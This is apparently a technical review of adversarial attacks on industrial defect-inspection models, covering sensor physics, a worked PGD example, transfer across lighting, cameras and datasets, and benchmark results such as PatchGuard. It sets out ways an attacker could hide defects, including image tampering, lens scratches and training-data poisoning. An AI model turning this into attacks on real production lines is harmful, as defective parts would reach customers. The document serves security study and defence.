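# Do adversarial image attacks on industrial inspection carry over to other datasets, cameras, lighting and backgrounds?

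## How inspection images are made and what it means for an attack to transfer

Automated visual inspection uses cameras and software to check manufactured parts for defects such as cracks, scratches, bad welds or missing components. In many factories the software is now a neural network trained on images of earlier parts. Someone who computes the right small change to an image, called an adversarial perturbation, can make such a network give a wrong answer. On an inspection line, the most harmful result is that a defective part passes as good.

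An attacker computes the perturbation on images from one imaging setup, which is a combination of camera, lens, lighting, background and image processing. This is the source setup, and a different setup on which the perturbation has to work is the target setup. How well success on the source predicts success on the target depends on what a camera does to a faint pattern and on how a model turns pixels into a decision.

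### One part, from lamp to decision

When a camera photographs a machined bracket, the brightness of each point is roughly the light falling on it multiplied by the share the surface reflects. The difference in brightness between a mark and the metal around it therefore grows and shrinks with the lighting. On a scale of 0 to 255, a printed dot that reflects 10% less light than the surrounding metal appears 13 grey levels darker where the metal is at 128, but only 3 levels darker where the metal is at 30. In glare, both can reach 255, and the dot disappears. The lens also averages away any pattern finer than it can resolve and usually darkens the corners of the image a little.

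EMVA's *Standard for Characterization of Image Sensors and Cameras* (2021), which the European Machine Vision Association issues for camera makers, sets out what happens in the sensor. Photons strike a pixel during the exposure, a fraction of them free electrons, and the electronics turn the charge into a voltage, amplify it and round it to a whole grey value. Each stage adds noise. In the standard's linear model the variance of the grey value is

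σ² = K² (σ_d² + μ_e) + 1/12

where μ_e is the average number of electrons the light frees (the variance of that number equals its mean), σ_d is the noise present in darkness, K is the gain in grey levels per electron, and 1/12 comes from the rounding. Suppose a camera reaches 255 at 10,000 electrons, so that K is 0.0255, and has a dark noise of 5 electrons. A mid-grey pixel holding 5,000 electrons then fluctuates by about 1.8 grey levels.

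A pattern one grey level strong is weaker than that noise at any single pixel, but it can still fool a model. The noise is independent from pixel to pixel, so it largely cancels when the model sums over many pixels. The pattern's contributions add up because the attacker has chosen its sign at every pixel. Over 10,000 equally weighted pixels, the pattern contributes 10,000 units and the noise typically about 180, so sensor noise is a poor defence against a pattern that covers the whole image.

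The raw values next pass through the image signal processor (ISP), the part of the camera that turns them into a finished picture. Most colour sensors measure one colour per pixel, and the ISP fills in the other two from neighbouring pixels. It may also remove noise, which flattens fine patterns, and sharpen edges, which exaggerates them. A common brightness correction curve (a gamma of 2.2) makes the same small change in raw values more than four times as large in a shadow at 5% of full brightness as in a highlight at 80%. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021), which did not study factory images, shows that one altered raw image produces a distinct pattern in each ISP. A monochrome inspection camera skips the colour step and may skip most of the others, which leaves the pattern closer to what the sensor recorded.

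Saving the image in 8 bits per channel then rounds every value to a whole grey level, which wipes out many changes smaller than half a level. Laboratory tests can miss this effect because they often keep the perturbed image in memory as decimal numbers. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies several studies that test attacks this way and recommends saving images as PNG or JPG before taking any measurements. PNG preserves the rounded values exactly, while JPG discards fine detail within blocks of eight by eight pixels. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) reports that compression often undid small perturbations on general image classifiers but stopped doing so as the perturbations grew. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial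 Examples* (2026) reports a similar result, also outside factories. Light compression or slight blur weakened attacks on detectors of AI-generated images a little, but the detectors still misclassified most of the distorted fakes.

Most inspection software then shrinks the image before passing it to the model. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of inspection models by researchers at the car-parts maker Valeo and at Intel, uses 256 by 256 pixels as its standard size. If the camera delivers 2,048 by 2,048 pixels and the software shrinks the image by averaging, each new pixel is the mean of 64 old ones. A fine checkerboard of plus and minus 8 grey levels added to the original image cancels completely. If the signs are random, about one level remains, and if the sign is the same across each block, all 8 remain. The model turns the small image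 into a score, and a threshold on that score decides whether the bracket passes or is rejected.

### Inspection models and what their scores mean

A classifier gives the whole image one label, such as "good" or "scratched". An object detector draws a labelled box around each defect. Both need labelled examples of the defects they detect, but defects are scarce on a well-run line, so many factories use an anomaly detector, which engineers train mostly or only on good parts. It scores how unusual a new part looks.

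PatchCore, one of the anomaly detectors Baitieva and colleagues test, uses a network pretrained on ordinary photographs to turn each small region of an image into a list of numbers, called its features. It stores the features of good parts in a memory bank. For a new part, it measures how far each region's features are from the nearest stored ones, and a large distance gives a high anomaly score. To hide a scratch from a detector like this, an attacker must move the scratched region's features closer to those of good metal, whereas an attack on a classifier only has to push the image across the boundary between two labels.

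Inspection models make two kinds of error. A missed defect (a false negative) lets a bad part through, while a false alarm (a false positive) stops a good one. Baitieva and colleagues note that missed defects cost producers significantly more. The most common score for anomaly detectors, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), does not weight the two errors differently. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen defective part gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gives 0.5. If two defective parts score 0.9 and 0.6, and three good ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the defective part has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, and AUROC is 0.83.

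An inspection system can have a respectable AUROC and still be nearly useless in production. On VAD, a dataset with more than 20 types of real production defects, PatchCore reached an AUROC of 88.0%. But when Baitieva and colleagues set the threshold so that only 2% of defective parts got through, PatchCore cleared just 16.5% of the good parts, and people would have had to check the rest. AUROC also doesn't depend on the threshold a station uses. If brighter light raised every score by the same amount, AUROC would not change, but a station with a fixed threshold might reject every part. An attack study therefore needs to report the threshold, because a defect escapes only when its score falls below it.

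The same benchmark shows that resizing affects how well detectors work, which makes it part of the system under attack. Averaged over three datasets, PatchCore's AUROC rose from 88.3% at 128 pixels to 94.1% at 512. RD4AD, a detector in which one network is trained to reproduce the features of another, peaked at 90.7% at 256 pixels and fell to 82.5% at 512. Two stations with the same camera but different resizing can therefore differ in how well they find defects, even without an attack.

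The usual score for an object detector is mean average precision, or mAP. A predicted box counts as correct only if it overlaps the true box enough. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A 10-by-10-pixel box shifted two pixels sideways from the true one has an overlap of 80/120, or 0.67, so it is correct if the required overlap is 0.5 and an error if it is 0.75. In *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define average precision as the share of correct boxes, averaged over object classes at one required overlap, and mAP as the mean of this over several overlaps. They warn that definitions vary between papers.

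An attack can lower mAP by shifting boxes a few pixels, even if every defect still triggers a rejection. The false negative rate, which is the number of missed objects divided by the number of all objects, is closer to what a factory cares about. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish attacks that make a detector miss objects from attacks that make it report objects that aren't there. On a production line, the first kind would lead to defective parts being shipped, and the second to good parts being scrapped.

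### How an attacker computes a perturbation

Training a network means adjusting its internal weights to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the output is wrong. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to increase the loss. In the notation of Wang and colleagues, with a clean image x, its correct label y, a model f and a loss L, the aim is

x_adv = arg max L(f(x′), y), over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

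The bound ε keeps the change small, usually under the maximum norm, which means that no pixel value may change by more than ε. A typical value in the literature is 16/255, or 16 grey levels. This is close to nine times the noise in the camera example above and can be visible on a smooth surface.

The standard method for finding x_adv is projected gradient descent (PGD), which in spite of its name climbs the loss when an attacker uses it. One step is

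x_new = Π [ x_old + α · sign(∇L(f(x_old), y)) ]

The gradient ∇L gives the direction to change each pixel to raise the loss. The attacker moves each pixel by a fixed amount α in that direction. The projection Π then pulls back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value.

In a simplified example, an image of a defective part has three pixels with values 100, 150 and 200. The model computes z = 0.05·x₁ − 0.04·x₂ + 0.02·x₃ − 2.7, converts z into a defect probability, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and rejects the part if the probability is above 0.5. Here z is 0.30 and the probability is 0.57, so the model rejects the part. Lowering z raises the loss, so the attack lowers the first and third pixels and raises the second. With a step size α of 3 levels and a limit ε of 4 levels on the total change to each pixel, one step gives 97, 153 and 197. Now z is −0.03 and the probability is 0.49, so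 the part passes. A second step would give 94, 156 and 194, but the projection limits the values to 96, 154 and 196, where z is −0.14.

This is a white-box attack, since it needs the victim model's weights. Without those weights, the attacker computes the perturbation on a surrogate model they control and hopes it also works on the victim model in the factory.

### What changes when an attack transfers

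The three-pixel example shows the difference between the two main cases. Suppose the same defective part is imaged under light that is 10% brighter, so that the pixels read 110, 165 and 220 and z starts at 0.60. The finished perturbation (−4, +4, −4) still subtracts 0.44, which leaves z at 0.16 and the defect probability at 0.54, so the part goes to the reject bin and the attack fails. This is a case of image-side transfer, in which the model stays fixed and the perturbation is added to images from another setup. The example is favorable to the attacker because a linear model has the same gradient for every image. In a deep network the gradient changes with the image, so a perturbation may push in a less effective direction as well as lose its margin.

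Suppose the light stays the same but the victim model has weights of 0.05, 0.04 and −0.02, the last two with signs opposite to the original model's. The perturbation then adds 0.04 to the victim's defect score, so the attack makes detection slightly more likely. In model-side transfer, the victim was trained on other data or built differently, and the attack's success depends on how far the two models respond to the same pixels in the same direction. *Beyond Boundaries* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a survey of transferable attacks, attributes successful transfer to the similar decision boundaries that models tend to form, particularly when their training data are similar. If that is right, two factories with the same network design but very different cameras should share fewer weaknesses than two with matching cameras.

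Most published work on transfer instead varies the architecture, meaning the design of the network. Attacks can become much less effective when it changes. Wang and colleagues attacked 1,000 everyday images with ten small signed-gradient steps, essentially the PGD procedure above, computed on a standard network, ResNet-50. The attack fooled ResNet-50 itself on 99.6% of the images, but its success on seven other ordinarily trained architectures was between 7.5% and 36.5%. A single large step fooled ResNet-50 on only 49.2% of the images but did better than the ten small steps on all seven others, so an attack can fit its surrogate too closely. The best methods in the comparison transfer far more reliably. None of these figures measures the effect of changing the camera or lighting, and they can't be used to estimate it.

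Surveys divide the field into categories that only partly match what a factory operator would want to know. The table sorts the categories from the object-detection survey and the 2026 review by what differs at the target.

| Category | Source | What differs at the target | Kind of transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-image | Nguyen and colleagues | The image; the model can stay the same | Image-side |
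| Cross-resolution | Nguyen and colleagues | The resolution at which the victim processes images | Mixed |
| Cross-training-dataset | Nguyen and colleagues | The victim's training data | Model-side, through data |
| Cross-backbone | Nguyen and colleagues | The network architecture, with the rest of the detector unchanged | Model-side, through architecture |
| Cross-model | Nguyen and colleagues | The whole detection algorithm | Model-side, through architecture |
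| Cross-model | Wang and colleagues | The victim's decision boundaries and features | Model-side, mostly through architecture |
| Cross-dataset | Wang and colleagues | The distribution of the victim's training data | Model-side, through data |
| Cross-domain | Wang and colleagues | The task and the meaning of the images | Model-side, through data and task |

Papers use these labels differently. *Beyond Boundaries* uses "cross-domain" for an attack crafted on one dataset that works on another for the same task, which is close to what the 2026 review calls "cross-dataset". More important for inspection, no category in the table isolates a change of camera, lamp or background while the model stays the same. Cross-image transfer is the closest, but its definition also covers two pictures taken one second apart by the same camera. A claim that an attack is "transferable" therefore means little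 without knowing what the experimenters changed.

### Where an attacker can get in

The US standards institute, NIST (2025), divides attacks by when they happen. Evasion attacks alter the input to a trained model, while poisoning attacks interfere with its training. For inspection, it helps to divide evasion attacks further by whether the attacker changes a stored file or the physical scene.

Changing files requires write access somewhere between camera and model, for example to the inspection computer, the network link or an image server. A pattern added later goes through less processing, and one written to memory after the resizing step avoids every loss described above. Time is a harder constraint. Nguyen and colleagues cite measurements in which some attacks on object detectors needed at most 0.05 seconds per image and others between one and more than ten minutes. On a line that makes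 a part every second, the slow methods work only if the attacker prepares one fixed pattern in advance and adds it to every image (a universal perturbation). Anyone with such access could also replace the picture of a cracked part with an old picture of a good one, or simply change the result, so a faint perturbation is worth the effort mainly where someone later compares the stored images with the parts.

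Changing the scene requires no access to computers, but it does require physical access to the part, the fixture behind it, the lamp or the camera, which a supplier, a line worker or a maintenance contractor may have. The pattern must then remain effective through every step from lighting to the decision threshold. Nguyen and colleagues describe the usual remedy, expectation over transformation, in which the attacker optimises the average result over many simulated changes of lighting and viewing angle instead of the result on one image. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), which also studies a setting outside factories, proposes attacking the camera with a small scratch on the lens or its protective cover. The paper argues that a scratch is better than a printed lens sticker because a routine check would reveal an unfamiliar sticker, whereas a scratch has an innocent explanation. That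 argument seems at least as strong on a dusty shop floor.

Access to the images or the part is separate from knowledge of the model. A white-box attacker needs a copy of the model, from the inspection computer, the vendor or an insider. NIST places a range of grey-box cases between full knowledge of the model and none, such as knowing the architecture but not the weights. Grey-box attacks are realistic against anomaly detectors because many of them build on the same published feature networks. An attacker who learns which network a factory uses can download it, but would still lack the factory's memory bank of good parts. Someone who can only feed parts through the station and watch which ones it rejects has a weak form of what NIST calls query access.

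Training-data attacks need write access to the images or their labels, possibly months before the model goes into service. *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (2026), a review of security in automated plants, gives the example of an attacker who injects faulty sensor data into the training set of a quality-control model. Transfer is a different question for these attacks because the damage is in the model and remains when the lighting changes. The exception is a backdoor, where the attacker trains the model to fail whenever a chosen pattern appears, and that pattern must still reach the model through the camera or the image file. NIST therefore lists control of both training and test data among the requirements for a backdoor.

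Experiments with mislabelled training images give some idea of how much a poisoned collection would harm an anomaly detector. Baitieva and colleagues replaced 16% of the supposedly good training images with images of defective parts, to imitate careless labelling. PatchCore's AUROC fell from 89.2% to 84.7%. The AUROC of SimpleNet, which is trained to separate good features from artificially disturbed ones, fell further, from 80.4% to 68.8%. An attacker who chose images specifically to hide one type of defect from the detector would probably need fewer of them.

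## What differs between cameras, lights and backgrounds on production lines

Even without an attack, an inspection model may start to miss defects it used to find when a lamp fades, a technician replaces a camera, or a new batch of castings arrives with a rougher finish. These changes cause domain shift, a difference between the images a model was trained on and those it processes in use. Several research groups have measured the effect of domain shift by testing the accuracy of inspection models on images taken under varied conditions, without adversarial perturbations. Such a baseline is needed to distinguish defects hidden by an attacker from those the model would have missed anyway.

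### Seven sources of variation

The differences between two inspection stations fall into seven groups.

| Source of variation | Typical cause | What changes in the image |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor and lens | New camera model, different lens, loose focus ring | Noise, sharpness, distortion, dark corners |
| Exposure and colour | Exposure time, gain, white balance, ageing lamp | Overall brightness and colour; detail lost in pure black or white |
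| Lighting geometry | Position, number and size of lamps; diffusers | Shadows, highlights, contrast of scratches and dents |
| Part pose | Part turned, tilted or nearer to the camera | Outline, scale and visible surfaces |
| Background or fixture | Different tray, clamp or conveyor; clutter | Everything around the part, and reflections on it |
| Surface finish | New batch or coating, tool wear, oil, dust | Texture of good surfaces, and how sharply they reflect |
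| File processing | Resizing, cropping, compression, noise removal | Fine detail |

These sources of variation usually change together. When a part sits crooked in its clamp, both its pose and the angle at which light strikes its surface change. On shiny metal, the change in lighting angle can affect the image much more than the change in pose.

### Why shiny metal changes more than a matt surface

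A matt surface, such as unglazed clay, scatters light in all directions and looks about equally bright from every side. Its brightness is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the incoming light and the perpendicular to the surface. If a lamp moves from 30 to 40 degrees off the perpendicular, the surface's brightness falls from 0.87 to 0.77 of its maximum, a loss of about 12%.

Polished metal reflects most light into a narrow bundle around the mirror direction, so the surface looks bright only to a camera inside that bundle. In the Phong model, a simple, common model of highlights, brightness is proportional to cosⁿ(α), where α is the angle between the mirror direction and the camera, and n is larger for smoother surfaces. Suppose n is 200 and the camera sits exactly in the mirror direction. If the lamp moves by 10 degrees, the brightness falls to cos²⁰⁰(10°), or about 5% of its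 original value. Tilting the part by 5 degrees can have the same effect, because a tilt turns the reflected light by twice its own angle.

The walls of a scratch face in different directions from the metal around it, so they reflect light differently. Engineers use both bright-field lighting, where the metal reflects the lamp's light into the camera and the scratch looks dark, and dark-field lighting, where that reflection misses the camera and the scratch may shine against dark metal. A model trained to find dark scratches on bright metal may therefore be given images of bright scratches on dark metal after someone moves a lamp. A longer exposure can't cause this reversal, since it brightens the scratch and its surroundings together.

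### M²AD: 120 photographs of every specimen

*Visual Anomaly Detection under Complex View-Illumination Interplay* (Cao, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic study of view and light together. Its dataset, M²AD, covers 999 specimens from ten categories of object, including metal motors, plastic tubes, wooden cubes and fabric dolls. The researchers made the defects themselves, such as holes, scrapes and bends. A turntable rotated each specimen in steps of 30 degrees, for 12 views. At each step, four bar lights and a ring light, switched on alone or in combination, produced ten lighting conditions, giving 120 photographs per specimen and 119,880 in total.

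A single camera took all the images, so differences between sensors do not affect the results. The effects of view and light are harder to separate because the lamps stay in place while the specimen turns, so every new view also changes the direction of the light on a given surface. Switching on more lamps also adds light, so exposure varies along with lighting geometry unless the camera compensates.

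Some defects are hard to see in many of the photographs. To find out which photographs showed a defect clearly, the team split the dataset into three parts, trained a separate detection network on each, and compared the networks' predictions with human annotations. They rejected a photograph if the predicted and annotated regions overlapped by less than 0.3, or if the network's confidence was below 0.5. On average, about 75% of the photographs of defects passed. A station with one fixed camera and one lamp could have a view of a defect that would fail this test.

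Cao and colleagues set two tasks. In M²AD-Invariant, a detector evaluates each photograph on its own, and the task excludes defect photographs that failed the visibility check. M²AD-Synergy includes those photographs, and the detector combines evidence from either the ten lighting conditions of one view or all 120 photographs of a specimen. The table gives AUROC in percent for five anomaly detectors.

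| Detector | One photograph (Invariant) | Ten lights, one view (Synergy) | All 120 photographs (Synergy) | All 120, at double the resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDO | 72.2 | 74.4 | 84.3 | 90.2 |
| RD++ | 78.8 | 80.2 | 89.4 | 89.7 |
| MSFlow | 60.5 | 64.2 | 78.3 | 79.0 |
| Dinomaly | 81.3 | 83.0 | 90.0 | 93.0 |
| INP-Former | 67.3 | 70.5 | 81.0 | 84.2 |

Dinomaly, the best of the five detectors on single photographs, scores 99.6% on MVTec AD, an older dataset with one view and one lighting condition. That is 18 points higher than its score on M²AD. The M²AD training images covered all 120 configurations of view and light, so the gap doesn't show how well a detector works under an unfamiliar lamp or angle. The gap also reflects different objects and very small defects, some of which cover only four pixels once the image is shrunk to 256 by 256. M²AD could be used to test detectors with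 one light or view left out of training, but Cao and colleagues don't report such a test.

The results by object also suggest that shiny surfaces don't explain all the detectors' errors. On single photographs, Dinomaly scored 87.9% on the metal holder and 84.9% on the metal motor, both above its average, and did worst on the fabric doll, at 71.7%. These scores don't contradict the physics of reflection, because the detectors had seen the metal parts under every light during training and the defects differ from object to object. But they suggest that a model can learn to cope with highlights if its training images include them.

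More photographs do not always help. RD++ lost 0.9 points when the number of photographs per specimen rose from 48 to 72. Cao and colleagues think that averaging the scores lets noise from uninformative photographs build up. Higher resolution helped CDO most, by about 6 points, but some of the underlying figures look odd. For CDO, Dinomaly and INP-Former, the score for fabric dice drops by 17 to 26 points at the higher resolution while the score for dolls rises by 26 to 30. Swapping the two rows by mistake would produce this pattern, and it would not change the averages. The RD++ results for four objects are identical to the decimal at both resolutions, so its tiny gain at the higher resolution may not come from a complete rerun.

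### What other datasets change and what they hold fixed

*Real-IAD* (2024) introduced a dataset of over 150,000 images of 30 kinds of object, taken from five views under one lighting condition. According to Cao and colleagues, several synchronised cameras took the images, so a change of view is also a change of camera unit.

*The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) varies the lighting instead. Its eight inspection scenarios include transparent and overlapping objects, and no method tested in the paper averaged more than 60% on AU-PRO, which measures how fully a detector marks the defective regions. *SuperAD* (2025), a competition entry that uses the dataset, lists at least four lighting conditions per scene: regular, underexposed, overexposed and lit by additional sources. MVTec, the machine-vision company that hosts the data, keeps two private test sets of the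 same scenes, one under regular and one under varied lighting. Because both sets show the same parts and defects, comparing a detector's scores on them isolates the effect of lighting, which isn't possible with the published M²AD scores.

*Industrial Anomaly Detection with Domain Shift* (2023) introduced AeBAD, a dataset of aircraft-engine blade photographs whose test images differ from the training images in view, lighting and background. *Robust Online Aero-Engine Blade Defect Detection via Dual-Alignment Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) adds a separate set of 1,857 blade images from real inspection sites, divided by production batch. Batches can differ in surface finish, tooling and handling, so a batch label does not isolate any one of these.

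In *Robust AD*, Pemula, Zhang and Dabeer (2025) list lighting, object pose and background clutter among the shifts between training and deployment. They built the RobustAD dataset because existing robustness tests relied on synthetic changes, which they believe often fail to capture the complexity of real ones.

Two further datasets share the name RAD. For the first *RAD*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2024) photographed foreign objects on work platforms from free viewpoints, with uneven lighting and blur. Of the 11 methods they tested, those with a memory bank of good examples and those trained with artificial defects performed better than the rest. The other *RAD* (2024) contains photographs of everyday objects, taken by a robot arm from 68 viewpoints under uncontrolled lighting. In their comparison of datasets, Cao and colleagues list it as having one lighting condition, which is correct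 for deliberate settings, although the light still varied.

| Dataset | Changed on purpose | Changed along with it | Held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| M²AD | Part pose, lamp combination | Amount of light; direction of light on each surface | Camera |
| MVTec AD 2 | Exposure, additional lamps | The meaning of a named condition, which varies by object | Viewpoint; in the private test sets, the whole scene |
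| AeBAD | View, lighting, background | Highlights, which move when the view changes | Type of part |
| Real-IAD | View | Camera unit | Lighting |
| RAD (robot arm) | View | Lighting and reflections | Type of camera |

No dataset in the table changes only the camera, so these datasets can't be used to measure how much a model's accuracy depends on the sensor and lens.

### How much accuracy real changes cost

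AeBAD measures the effect of changed conditions more directly than M²AD, because those conditions were missing from its training images. Baitieva and colleagues trained eight detectors on it and compared their AUROC under familiar conditions with their average under changed background, lighting and camera angle. Every detector scored lower under the changed conditions. PatchCore lost the least, from 71.9% to 70.3%, and GLASS, which learns from artificial defects, lost the most, from 72.7% to 55.6%. MSFlow fell from 62.2% to 50.7%, which is about as good as guessing. The detector with the smallest loss isn't necessarily the best choice. MMR, which AeBAD's creators designed for such shifts, lost 3.0 points but still scored 81.8%, well above PatchCore.

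Baitieva and colleagues also simulated changes on three other datasets by adding noise, blur, shadows, colour shifts and changes of perspective to existing images. These lowered scores far more than the real changes in AeBAD did. RD4AD fell 42 points, from 90.7% to 48.6%, compared with 3.7 points in AeBAD. It was the worst affected of the eight detectors in the simulated test and the third least affected in the real one. The two tests used different products, so the comparison isn't exact, but it supports the doubts of Pemula and colleagues about synthetic changes, which can be too harsh as well as too mild.

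Later results suggest that much of the weakness on AeBAD comes from the detectors and can be avoided. *NFAD* (2026) reports an AUROC of 91.0% for a detector that learns to filter out changes in how an image was taken, 10.7 points higher than Dinomaly on the same data.

A change in lighting alone can also sharply reduce a detector's performance. *SuperAD* cites a fall of 51.1% in MSFlow's AU-PRO score on MVTec AD 2 when the lighting changed from regular to mixed. It also matters whether the images become brighter or darker. *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) splits the public test images by lighting condition and compares two versions of the INP-Former detector, labelled M=1 and M=6. Overexposure slightly raised AUROC, by 0.7 points for M=1 and 1.1 for M=6, while underexposure lowered it by 2.6 and 4.0 points respectively. One of the additional lighting conditions lowered AUROC by 6.7 points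 for M=1 but only 2.5 for M=6, making it more harmful than underexposure for M=1 and less harmful for M=6. Engineers therefore can't rank lighting changes by severity without specifying the model.

These differences are based on few images, with 15 defective and 4 to 12 good ones per object in each condition. With 4 good images, AUROC compares 60 pairs of one defective and one good image, so reversing the order of one pair changes that object's score by 1.7 points. The results also come from one training run of each version, so the smallest changes may well be due to chance.

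### When the whole production scene or dataset changes

A manufacturer may want to move a model to another line, where several conditions change together. Track 1 of the IDA 2026 challenge, a competition in industrial defect analysis, tests this on circuit boards and similar products. Teams train on images from some production scenarios, then detect, locate and classify defects in scenarios they haven't seen. *Cross-Scenario Industrial Defect Detection via Domain-Robust Training and Metric-Aligned Selection* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2026) describes differences between scenarios in lighting, surface contamination and line setup.

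The total score of Li and colleagues' model hardly changed between images held back from the training data (0.596) and the official test (0.564), but its component scores changed much more. The score for locating defects fell from 0.826 to 0.489, while the score for screening, which means accepting clean boards and rejecting defective ones, rose from 0.543 to 0.696. Unfamiliar conditions are unlikely to have made screening easier, but the two sets may contain a different mix of boards and defects. Li and colleagues draw no conclusions about individual components from the official result. For a factory, a stable total score can hide a large loss in one ability, and these scores are not enough to tell whether light, dirt or line setup caused the loss here.

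Moving to a different dataset is an even broader change. *UniSpector* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) combines seven public datasets into a benchmark called Inspect Anything, with 67,173 images and 360 kinds of defect. A model receives up to five example images of a defect and has to find the same kind of defect in other images. It trains on some of the defect types in four datasets: GC10 (steel surfaces), Magnetic Tile, Real-IAD and MVTec AD. The test uses the remaining types from those four, and then all the types from three datasets not used in training: 3CAD (parts of consumer electronics), VISION (14 kinds of product) and VisA (12 kinds of object, including candles and capsules).

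With a required overlap of 0.5, UniSpector, the group's own model, had an average precision of 38.2% to 69.1% on new defects in the four familiar datasets (mean 56.0%). On the unfamiliar ones, it reached 14.1% on 3CAD, 15.3% on VISION and 32.8% on VisA (mean 20.7%), even though the example images came from those same datasets. More factory images in training don't always help. YOLOE, a general-purpose detector, got worse on 3CAD and VISION after training on the four familiar datasets and improved only on VisA.

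Kim and colleagues mainly blame differences in how the datasets were photographed, such as lighting, but their own colour statistics don't fit a simple version of that explanation. VISION and Real-IAD have similar average brightness and colour saturation, yet UniSpector scores 15.3% on VISION and 69.1% on Real-IAD. VisA has by far the most saturated colours of the seven datasets, yet UniSpector did better on it than on the other two unfamiliar datasets. Colour averages don't measure lighting geometry or sharpness, so imaging could still be a large part of the cause. But the products, materials and types of defect also differ between datasets, and the benchmark doesn't test their effects separately from those of imaging.

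Two studies can also use the same dataset but feed their models different images, because the files may be processed differently. Kim and colleagues used a version of Real-IAD at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, while Cao and colleagues list the originals at 2,000 to 5,000 pixels.

### Telling an attack from an ordinary failure

Suppose a researcher tests an attack on 100 defective parts. On the source setup, the model finds 90 of them without an attack, and the attack hides 63 of those 90. The attack success rate is 70%, and 73 defective parts pass inspection, including the 10 that the model misses even without an attack. On the target setup, which has a different lamp, the model finds only 50 without an attack, and the attack hides 20 of those, so 70 defective parts pass. Counting only the parts that pass would suggest that the attack transfers almost perfectly, although its success rate fell from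 70% to 40%.

Even the comparison between 70% and 40% may be misleading, because the 50 defects that the model still detects under the new lamp are probably the more obvious ones, which should be harder for an attack to hide. A fairer comparison uses only defective parts that the model detects in both setups. This requires photographs of the same parts in both, as in M²AD or the private test sets of MVTec AD 2.

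Domain shift can also make an attack look weaker than it is. In the earlier three-pixel example, brighter light kept the perturbed part above the threshold, so the attack failed. With an anomaly detector, the same light may also raise the scores of good parts and cause false alarms. Baitieva and colleagues suggest that most of the detectors they tested could even be used to detect such shifts. If an engineer then raises the threshold to stop the false alarms, the perturbed part could pass.

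## Attacks on industrial defect detectors within one dataset

In the best-documented attacks on industrial anomaly detectors, the imaging setup stays the same. Researchers take a test photograph of a product, compute a perturbation for it using the detector under test, and score the altered photograph with that same detector. These tests show how much harm a small change can do under the conditions most favorable to the attacker.

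The first such attacks targeted sensor data rather than images. Khan and Krawczyk (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, cite early work, APAE (2021), that attacked detectors of unusual sensor readings in computer-controlled machinery. For factory images, they cite AdvRAD (2024), a defence based on a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from pictures. The model is trained on good parts, and its noise removal is meant to weaken an attacker's perturbation as well.

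### What eight grey levels do to a detector

Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues (2025), in *PatchGuard*, tested ten existing detectors and one of their own on eight datasets. Six show products or textures: MVTec AD, VisA, BTAD (three industrial products), MPDD (metal parts), WFDD (woven fabric) and DTD-Synthetic (artificial textures). The other two contain medical scans. The attack used 1,000 steps of PGD and changed each pixel by at most 8 of 255 grey levels. It raised the anomaly scores of good parts and lowered those of defective ones.

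The team also tried to harden six of the existing detectors by adversarial training, which trains a model on images that an attack has perturbed. The table gives AUROC in percent on MVTec AD.

| Detector | Ordinary, no attack | Ordinary, attacked | Hardened, no attack | Hardened, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 99.1 | 3.9 | 92.3 | 14.3 |
| SimpleNet | 99.6 | 2.3 | 91.1 | 18.1 |
| ReContrast | 99.5 | 0.0 | 93.8 | 5.1 |
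| GeneralAD | 99.2 | 13.7 | 84.6 | 24.7 |
| DRAEM | 98.0 | 5.1 | 83.0 | 19.2 |
| GLASS | 99.9 | 6.7 | 84.2 | 26.7 |
| PatchGuard | 94.7 | 12.9 | 88.1 | 71.1 |

Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, so 3.9% means the attack almost completely reversed PatchCore's ranking. Such low values are possible because the attacker perturbs images of good parts as well as defective ones. In the earlier AUROC example, two defective parts scored 0.9 and 0.6, and three good ones scored 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. Lowering both defective scores by 0.25 cuts AUROC from 0.83 to 0.67. Also raising the good scores by 0.25 cuts it to 0.33. An attacker who only wants defective parts to pass has no reason to alter images of good ones, so these figures overstate the harm from hidden defects alone.

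PatchGuard averaged 89.3% without an attack and 74.1% with one across all eight datasets. Without the medical scans, the averages fall to 87.2% and 70.3% across the six remaining datasets, which cover products and textures.

### How PatchGuard resists the attack

Adversarial training does little for most anomaly detectors because they learn only from good parts. They can learn to ignore perturbations on good metal, but they never train on a perturbed scratch. Nafez and colleagues therefore train PatchGuard on artificial defects too. A pretrained network first estimates which region of a good image shows the object rather than the background. The software places a tilted rectangle there, with sides 5% to 30% as long as those of the image, and distorts everything inside it. The rectangle's position determines exactly which pixels to label as defective. The detector then trains on good and distorted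 images, each with and without a perturbation.

The detector is a vision transformer, a network that divides the image into patches (256 here) and lets each patch draw on information from the others through a mechanism called attention. It gives each patch an anomaly score and averages the five highest to score the whole image. An extra term in the training loss spreads each patch's attention over more of the other patches. Without this term, AUROC under attack on MVTec AD fell from 71.1% to 60.7%. A version without the term that also restricted attention to fewer patches reached 51.7%.

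The mathematical argument for spreading attention is less convincing than these experiments. It starts from a desired change in the output of an attention layer and asks how large a change δ in the layer's input would produce it. The result is

‖δ‖ ≤ λ_max · ‖U‖

where U depends on the desired output change and λ_max comes from the inverse of the attention pattern. Nafez and colleagues argue that λ_max is larger when attention is spread out, so the attacker should need a larger δ. But the inequality only gives an upper limit on δ. A higher upper limit doesn't prove that a small change will fail.

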